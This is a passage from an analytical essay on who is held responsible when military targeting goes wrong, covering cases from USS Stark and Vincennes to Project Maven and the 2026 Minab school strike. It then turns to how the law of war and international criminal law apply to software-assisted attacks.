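Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm. If Maven had made strikes much more precise and nothing else had changed, deaths per strike should have fallen. But the data are not good evidence that Maven increased harm either, because deaths might have risen further without it. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, and the Somali counts neither support nor refute that. Somalia may also not have been typical. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so reviewers there may have worked under less scrutiny than elsewhere.

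The figures are consistent with the possibility that software does harm mainly by helping an army strike more often, whatever its effect on the accuracy of each strike. Bot Mutiny notes that one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster. Even a better count of civilian deaths would cover only some of the mistakes a reviewer can make. Airwars records people killed by strikes, so its totals would be the same if Maven and its analysts had missed every al-Shabaab attack on a village or a base in those two years.

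## Who was held to account after missed and false alerts

Armed forces usually hold an inquiry when a missed threat kills their own people. The best-documented comparison between a missed threat and a false one involves two American warships in the Persian Gulf. The crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an attacker approach and did almost nothing, and just over a year later the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

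### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark, killing 37 of the crew. The ship was patrolling international waters, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the Department of the Navy (2018) later released a declassified copy of the report. Sharp found that the watch had tracked the fighter continuously once the ship's radar detected it. An American radar aircraft had warned the watch of the fighter's approach at 8 p.m., about an hour before the attack, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

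The fighter changed course and speed several times, each time coming closer. The watch assumed that it would pass no nearer than 11 nautical miles and got ready to collect data for a routine report, although the fighter's missiles had a range of about 38. When it turned towards the ship at 30 miles, the watch had less than five minutes left. Nobody was at the weapons control officer's post. The technician in charge of a fire control radar and the ship's close-range defensive gun had left the room on personal business. Nobody armed the decoy launchers until seconds before the first missile hit, and the ship never fired.

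The captain, Glenn Brindel, knew that an Iraqi fighter was flying towards the central Gulf. About 15 minutes before the attack, he asked why another ship was reporting the fighter's position when the Stark had not yet detected it. Nobody told him when the Stark's radar picked it up, and he went to his cabin. His second-in-command spent the last five minutes before the attack in the combat information centre, where the watch tracks contacts, without finding out what was happening.

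Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship against the first missile if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He recommended a court-martial for Brindel, officials said in the newspaper's *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy decided against a trial. It reprimanded Brindel and the weapons officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, and both left the service, according to the newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

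In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel admitted that the watch had been deficient but mainly blamed the ship's radars and electronics, which he said "did not function as advertised". Sharp's own report supports him on one piece of equipment, listing the air search radar's automatic detector-tracker as out of order. But the watch had the fighter on radar anyway, and a broken tracker doesn't explain the empty posts.

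It would be harsh to blame the watch for not shooting at the aircraft earlier, because Iraq was not an enemy of the United States and a mistaken shot could have killed an innocent pilot. But the watch also skipped steps that had almost no downside, such as calling the captain and filling the empty posts. If failing to prepare for an attack is a thousand times as bad as disturbing a captain for no reason, calling him does less expected harm than not calling whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,001.

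### USS Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The Navy in effect responded to a missed alert by lowering its threshold for opening fire.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. The crew labelled the new contact "unidentified assumed hostile". Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

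The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired, and it was sending a type of identification code that civilian aircraft use.

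Soon after the airliner took off, an operator picked up a military code and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft near the Bandar Abbas airfield, because the operator had pointed the equipment there and it did not follow the airliner automatically. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently.

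Crowe points out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that its makers had never advertised it as able to. It displayed the right altitude, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner. Writers on automation often present the incident as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), for example, write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew misread data under stress, which is a different failure from algorithm aversion, so training them to trust the machine's advice would not have helped much. Crowe suggested a display that shows whether a contact is climbing or descending.

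Crowe examined the mistakes one by one and doubted that any of them had decided the outcome. An attacker could also use a civilian code or fly along a civilian air corridor. Even without the mistakes, Rogers would have faced an unknown aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading straight for his ship during a battle and was not answering warnings. But nearly all of this would have been true of any airliner that left for Dubai at that moment with its crew not listening to the warning frequency, so it did little to distinguish an attack from a scheduled flight. The altitude was better evidence, and the ship's crew got it wrong. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides nearby, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

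Early leaks suggested that the sailors would take the blame, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* indicates. But Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and wrote that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". The regional commander had censured one officer, whose name is blacked out in the published report. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying the information he passed to Rogers. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

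Rogers kept his command until 1989 and later received a medal for his service as captain. The United States eventually compensated the families without admitting fault.

Crowe's defence of Rogers focuses on the few minutes Rogers had to decide. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters at the time. If Rogers had less than five minutes partly because he had chased gunboats towards a busy airfield, it is fair to trace some of the blame to that choice, even if firing was reasonable once he was there.

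### What the two captains can prove

In experiments, people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Kahn and colleagues cite this research in their study of West Point cadets, and suggest it helps explain why militaries worry more about officers following bad advice than about officers rejecting good advice. One study they cite, *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991) by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, described a tennis player who hopes a rival will fall ill from an ingredient in a salad dressing. Many participants thought it worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to say nothing while the rival ordered it, although the intention and the result were the same. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between judgments of harmful action and inaction,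 with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77.

The Navy's treatment of the two captains shows the opposite pattern. Brindel lost his career after his crew failed to act, while Rogers kept his after he acted and killed far more people. But the two cases also differ in many other ways.

| | USS Stark | USS Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 37 American sailors | 290 passengers and crew of an Iranian airliner |
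| What the crew assumed about the aircraft | It would fly past | It was hostile until something showed otherwise |
| Time available | About an hour after the first warning | Less than five minutes |
| Where the captain was | In his cabin | In the combat information centre, directing a battle |
| Precautions that remained | Filling empty posts, calling the captain, arming the decoys | Checking the altitude, repeating warnings that nobody had answered |
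| Rules of engagement | Those in force before the attack | Those revised because of it |

Any of these differences could explain the result. An institution may care more about its own dead than about foreign dead, or it may punish neglect more readily than a mistake made under pressure. The result could also be chance. If each captain had independently had a 50% chance of being punished, there would have been a one in four chance that the Navy punished Brindel and cleared Rogers.

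Most of the experiments also ask about people with no special duty to step in. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions*, found that the gap narrows when a person's role makes them responsible for the victim, as a captain's does. The two cases are therefore compatible with the psychology. Still, an officer who knew only how these two careers went could reasonably have concluded that firing was safer for a career than waiting.

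A more recent miss shows that Brindel's case does not generalise. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of the command post without setting off any alarm. The Army's reviewers found that radar had not detected the drone and that "every effort" had gone into preventing deaths, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. In the unredacted parts of their review, they recommended commendations but no discipline.

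The people on duty to defend the soldiers in Kuwait deserve much more leniency than the Stark's watch because, unlike the watch, they could not see the attacker. It is less clear how much leniency their commanders deserve. The Army had moved the soldiers' unit from a nearby base to a wooden-sided building at the port. Soldiers told CBS News, in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, that before the war they had seen intelligence that the site was on an Iranian target list. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, complained to Congress in November that leaders had ignored warnings about the site's weak defences.

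The Army's review was poorly suited to test that complaint. An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said that the investigators set out to establish facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The fact that the review recommended no punishments is therefore weak evidence that nobody did anything wrong.

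### When the machine made the first mistake

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system twice misclassified friendly aircraft, and the missiles fired in response killed three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have corrected its classification.

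In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles had threatened the areas Patriot was defending. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a tiny rate of false alerts was dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board criticized Patriot's displays, software, protocols and whole operating philosophy. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. In some of the incidents, a person confirmed the target but had learned to trust the system and fire early.

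The Army had taught the crews to behave this way, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever wrote the guidance and approved the training. Both inquiries focused on the guidance and training rather than on individual crew members. This was fairer than blaming the crews for failures they had little control over, but neither inquiry identified anyone higher up who had to answer for the deaths.

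Software can lead to a wrongful attack without misclassifying anything, as it did in Syria in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. As Shabibi recounts from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

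The software correctly detected a vehicle. People then decided that it was a threat, apparently within minutes and during a raid in which they expected fighters to arrive or escape. Better detection put three harmless men in danger because nobody had combined it with a better way to identify them. Without Maven, the vehicle might well have driven past unnoticed. If it had been full of fighters, the same detection might have saved American soldiers.

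The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, from Manson's book, so for more than six years Barakat could not ask why the software had drawn attention to the vehicle or what the commander had checked afterwards. No public record shows that anyone faced consequences.

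### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, gives a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

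The school stood on land once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound, less than 100 yards from the area still in military use. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website, but American targeting records still listed the building as a military facility.

One intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst's remarks went into a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting, according to a June Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody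 corrected the entry.

The entry went into the Maven Smart System with many others, and the site was recommended as a target for the first day. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that the order left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

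They also said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Minab was therefore both a false alert and a missed one, because the targeting process put forward a harmless building as a target and nothing warned people that the record behind it was years out of date.

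A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor ...", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. If they are right, Palantir had reason to ask what Centcom's staff believed about Maven, especially since some of its employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. There is no public information on whether any of them knew about this belief. If they knew and said nothing, the contract would be a poor excuse. Most of the fault for the misunderstanding lies with the command if they didn't know, because it should have known what its main targeting tool checked.

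By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, cutting several teams by about 90% to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve the team. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials were not sure it would have exposed the error.

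One person could probably have done little alone. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes to compare a site with recent images and public listings, one person would have needed more than eight working weeks to check 1,000 sites, while ten people could have checked them in a little over four eight-hour days.

### Over-reliance on AI or human failure

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. On this account, people failed to notice changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI could have helped prevent the disaster, because it can take in far more information than people and even an internet search would have turned up the school. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian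 drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike, also told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site, not the AI.

The two explanations agree about how the record came to be wrong but disagree about why nobody found the mistake in the days before the strike. On that question, the Los Angeles Times account deserves more weight because it comes from officials directly involved in the investigation, months after the strike, whereas Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after it. But these officials are also anonymous, and they could share only part of what they knew.

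Albergotti's sources are probably right that software could have caught the error. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it says it has already found some. But the normal practice the sources describe shows why the AI available in February might not have helped. Human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two and send a site for an automated comparison of old and new images only if something seems odd. A reviewer with an outdated file and no recent picture has no reason to be suspicious, so the sites that most need the comparison are unlikely to get it.

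No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, who says that people kept the final authority over what to attack. This is compatible with the claim of over-reliance, which is about how much those people checked before they used their authority. Since software cannot deserve blame, the answer "humans, not AI" is incomplete unless it identifies which humans were to blame.

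The analyst who noticed and recorded the change in 2019 seems the least to blame. The managers who left two databases unconnected had years to fix the problem, and the US Government Accountability Office had criticised the system in 2020. Although the managers could not have known about this school, they could have foreseen that some observation would fail to reach a targeting file.

The case against Centcom depends partly on whether it requested target vetting, and that is still not public. Under American doctrine, vetting is an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, says that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If Centcom skipped the check,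 that would be a more serious fault than trusting a database that other people had vetted.

Hegseth and the officials who set the schedule had the most control over how many people checked the targets and how long the checks could take. They could foresee that fewer reviewers and less time would mean more mistakes. Their best defence is that the remaining checks might have been enough if others had done their jobs, and that a civilian-harm team might have missed the school as well. This reduces their share in causing these particular deaths, but it does much less to justify their decision to run the risk.

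### Nine months later

The officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A preliminary review reached much the same conclusion by early March. Cooper, whose own command had carried out the strike, ordered a full investigation, which began that month. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, he linked the destruction of the school to an American attack and promised transparency.

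In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Also in July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials said the main investigation had been all but complete for several months, and a United Nations mission had found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. At the end of November, the Pentagon had not published its conclusions, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility or announced any punishment.

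Hegseth is the only named official who has faced formal proceedings in Washington that mention the school. In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment that cite the deaths in Minab, the cuts to civilian-harm staff and the dismissal of senior military lawyers. The House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, which stalled the effort, according to Kime's *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January and could try again. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) describes a conviction as less likely, because Democrats will not have the required two-thirds of the Senate. The articles also concern the legality of the whole war and of killings at sea, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would settle who was responsible for what happened at the school.

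Relatives of the dead are suing the United States for compensation in a Tehran court, which held the first hearing on 24 November. That week the father of Ali, a pupil killed in the attack, visited the ruins for the first time since it happened. He told EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best radars and satellites had attacked the school. The Pentagon's investigators can probably answer much of that question already.

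## What the law of war and criminal law require

The law of war has no special rules for software that flags contacts. It regulates attacks, and its duties fall on the people who plan or decide on them. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and apply only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, a navy that fires on a suspicious boat and kills someone has to justify the killing under human rights law and the rules on self-defence, which are generally stricter.

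### Checking the target

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that it took "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. An army with more means of checking targets must therefore do more to check them. Guards with a zoom camera and a minute to spare must use the camera, while guards without one must do their best with binoculars. An army that chooses when to start a war will also struggle to argue that it had no time to check its first targets.

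If doubt remains after the check about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52 requires the same presumption for a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a place of worship, home or school, when it is doubtful whether the building is making an effective contribution to military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, which is partly why governments disagree about how far the presumption restricts a commander who is protecting troops.

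Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a genuine military target is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no ratio for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so a camp that counts a bystander's death as five times as bad as a soldier's can't cite the law for that number.

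The proportionality rule does little to stop an attack based on a false alert. An officer who is convinced that a boat is an attack craft expects no civilian deaths from destroying it, so the attack will seem proportionate however many fishermen are aboard. Only verifying the target can correct the mistake. A missed alert can also distort the proportionality assessment if the software fails to detect a family beside a real target.

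These articles only partly cover the coastal station's fishing boat, because most of them protect civilians on land. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, goes further. It exempts small coastal fishing vessels from attack while they are innocently employed, and it calls on attackers to take all feasible measures to identify their targets. The manual is influential but not binding.

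### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. So its text did not bind either side in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

Customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it, fills most of this gap. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets bind every state. The US government criticised the study's methods, but it accepts that distinction and proportionality are binding and tells its forces to take feasible precautions.

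The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders must still decide how much information is enough, and a machine's high-confidence label is part of the information they weigh.

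### When a commander may rely on a flag

Courts judge an attack by what the commander could have known beforehand. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this imaginary person the reasonable military commander, who has a real commander's training and works under the same time pressure.

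Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision-support systems strain this standard. Commanders are supposed to weigh each attack in context, but the software gives them an estimate of civilian deaths first. If that estimate is three, a commander who learns of visitors next door may raise it to five, while someone who had not seen the first estimate would have estimated fifteen. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dorsey adds that software can produce target lists so long that staff skip verification. Like Ringquist and Thompson, she warns of deskilling.

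One of Dorsey's examples, the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", predates the current software. Several militaries have used such a value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike needs no higher-level approval. Formally, the value determines only who decides, not whether the strike is lawful. Dorsey fears that in practice officers come to treat any strike below it as acceptable.

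Her worry about anchoring is well founded, but she gives little weight to the fact that investigators can check numbers. They can compare an estimate of three deaths with what happened, and if the software's estimates are usually too low, they can prove it. They can't do that with a commander's unrecorded feeling that the harm would not be excessive. The better remedy may be for commanders to write down their own estimate before they see the software's.

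If the standard depends on what competent commanders ordinarily do, and they ordinarily accept flags after a glance, a glance may come to seem reasonable. Courts can resist this by asking what a careful commander would have done, as they do when a whole profession has become careless.

Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to support the judgements the law requires, but that this permission has limits and legal responsibility cannot pass to the machine. The exact limits are unsettled. A sensible test for relying on a flag is whether the commander knows what its score means in the present conditions and has used whatever independent evidence there was time to get.

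The officer who approved the helicopter attack after eight seconds fails this test if a camera was available. If the engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, and only one contact in a thousand at sea is hostile, its score of 91% would mean only about a 1 in 100 chance that the boat was an attacker. The officer might have an excuse if nobody had explained this, but the commander who put the classifier into service should have asked about it.

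In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. It added that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This reasoning would protect an army whose checks caught nearly every false alert, but not the coastal station if its officers approved attacks on flags alone, because about 96% of its flags are wrong at the lenient setting.

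Software can also make an attack harder to justify legally. If it warns of children in a building and the commander ignores the warning without a good reason, the commander cannot claim to have used the available information reasonably.

### Why an honest mistake is seldom a crime

Breaking a rule of war does not always make someone a criminal. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under its statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. A soldier who destroys a school bus, sincerely believing it is a troop carrier, has not intentionally attacked civilians, even if the belief was careless.

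In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. US military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

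It is disputed whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The judges in Galić's case held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but that negligence was not. ICC judges have read their own statute more narrowly. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, by the international lawyer Marta Bo, cites a 2008 decision in which they required direct intent for attacks on civilians.

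The table shows how the two standards apply to the person who approved the attack on the fishing boat, assuming that the attack took place during an armed conflict and that the military's own law punishes neglect of duty.

| What the person believed | War crime on the ICC's reading | War crime on the Galić reading | Neglect of duty or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a fishing boat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
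| It might well be a fishing boat, but the attack could go ahead anyway | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| It was an attack craft, although they had not used the camera | No | No | Probably |
| It was an attack craft, after a proper check | No | No | No |

Recklessness differs from carelessness in that the person is aware of a risk. The more an officer trusts the 91% figure, the less likely the officer is to be aware of a risk, so persuasive software can protect its user from a conviction.

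Mistakes that start in a database are even harder to prosecute. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency there. The databases meant for catching such errors did not have the embassy's current address. The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, since another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

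### People who build, supervise and command

Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions as software takes over more of the work, because if people mainly supervise, harm will mostly follow from something they failed to do. She also expects prosecutors to have to argue about which risks the accused could foresee and understand, because few of the people involved will have wanted to hurt a civilian. These predictions were untested when she wrote in 2025, since nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting software.

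Engineers are often hard to hold criminally responsible. An engineer who trains a classifier on too few pictures may have finished work years before the attack, and several other people will have made decisions in between. Bo thinks courts would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, but warns that with some kinds of AI nobody may be able to establish what caused the output. The ICC's rules on accomplices are another obstacle because they cover people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and an engineer who wanted to sell a good product had no such purpose. Criminal law would reach an engineer who deliberately designed software to flag civilians, but is unlikely to reach one who did too little testing.

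She also worries that courts will convict the nearest operator because that is easiest. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander thinks the estimate was sound. When software is involved, both can blame it too.

Under the ICC's statute, command responsibility makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but the doctrine still requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the officer who approved the attack honestly took the fishermen for attackers, the officer committed no war crime, so the commander is not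 liable under this doctrine. Nor can the commander be liable for a crime by the software, since it is not a subordinate and cannot commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy propose treating it as a "digital subordinate" to get round this problem, but a court would have to change the doctrine to adopt their proposal.

### The UN mission's report on Minab

The clearest attempt so far to apply these rules to a strike that software helped to prepare is a UN report on the attack on the school in Minab. Three independent experts on the fact-finding mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on the attack in September 2026. The full report, which also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, draws on interviews with 73 people, satellite images and video, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

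The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no sign of military use. It also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the naval compound next door. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that survivors had said missiles struck the school twice.

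According to CNA's Reuters account, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission held that the American failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. It found that the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story, published under the same headline, adds that the Americans had relied on poorly verified intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. This claim should carry little weight for now because CNA's version does not include it.

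The finding on verification is convincing. The treaty names schools among the buildings that must be presumed civilian when there is doubt, and recent images and a public website would have raised that doubt. Comparing old and new images by hand was possible before the strike.

Recklessness is harder to establish because different people within a state know different things. One analyst knew in 2019 that the building had changed, but the people who approved the target in 2026 may not have known. Combining what each person knew can show that the United States had the information, but it does not show that any one of them had a guilty mind.

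A prosecutor could reply that the senior planners knew enough about the general risk. Suppose they knew that 1 in 100 of their unchecked records was wrong. If they attacked 1,000 such sites and the errors were independent, they could expect about 10 mistakes and would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making none. They would have been practically certain of hitting something they should not have, without knowing what. Most courts would probably hesitate to call this intent, since even careful armies can predict some mistakes over a long war. The argument is much better for recklessness, provided that the planners chose to skip checks that could have removed many of the errors.

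The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. Paragraph 126 of its report describes the suspected war crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack". Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), which reproduces the paragraph, finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, though it holds that the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. An indiscriminate attack usually means one that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, such as unguided rockets fired at a town. The missiles in Minab hit the building they were aimed at, which looks more like a precise attack on the wrong target. However, an attacker who never confirmed that the building was military could be said not to have aimed at a military objective at all.

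In March 2026 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed a more serious violation, the war crime of *intentionally* attacking a civilian object, when it bombed Evin prison in Tehran in 2025, according to Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*. Its milder finding on Minab is consistent with the view that the Americans made a mistake they had no right to risk. The ICC's statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor there would have to prove either an intentional attack on civilians or knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive.

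The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the mission made its finding without the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry (paragraph 126). The State Department did not immediately comment on the report. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the United States would "never target civilian targets", and President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Neither statement rebuts a finding of recklessness, which does not require anyone to have wanted to hit a school.

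The fact-finding mission's report is not legally binding. The mission cannot bring charges, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict. National or international prosecutors could use its evidence, but neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. For the court to take up the case, Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council would have to refer the matter, and the United States could veto a referral.

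### State responsibility without a guilty individual

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including when they disobey orders. Additional Protocol I repeats a 1907 rule that a party to a conflict must pay compensation for violating the law of war if the case demands it. The state can be held responsible even if nobody has identified a guilty officer.

In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft set out to attack the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia, but cluster bombs from two of them fell on a residential area and a school, killing 53 civilians, 12 of them schoolchildren. A claims commission the two countries had set up examined the attack in 2004. It did not believe that Eritrea had deliberately aimed at civilians and could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Eritrea was not a party to Additional Protocol I,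 so the commission applied Article 57 of the protocol as customary law.

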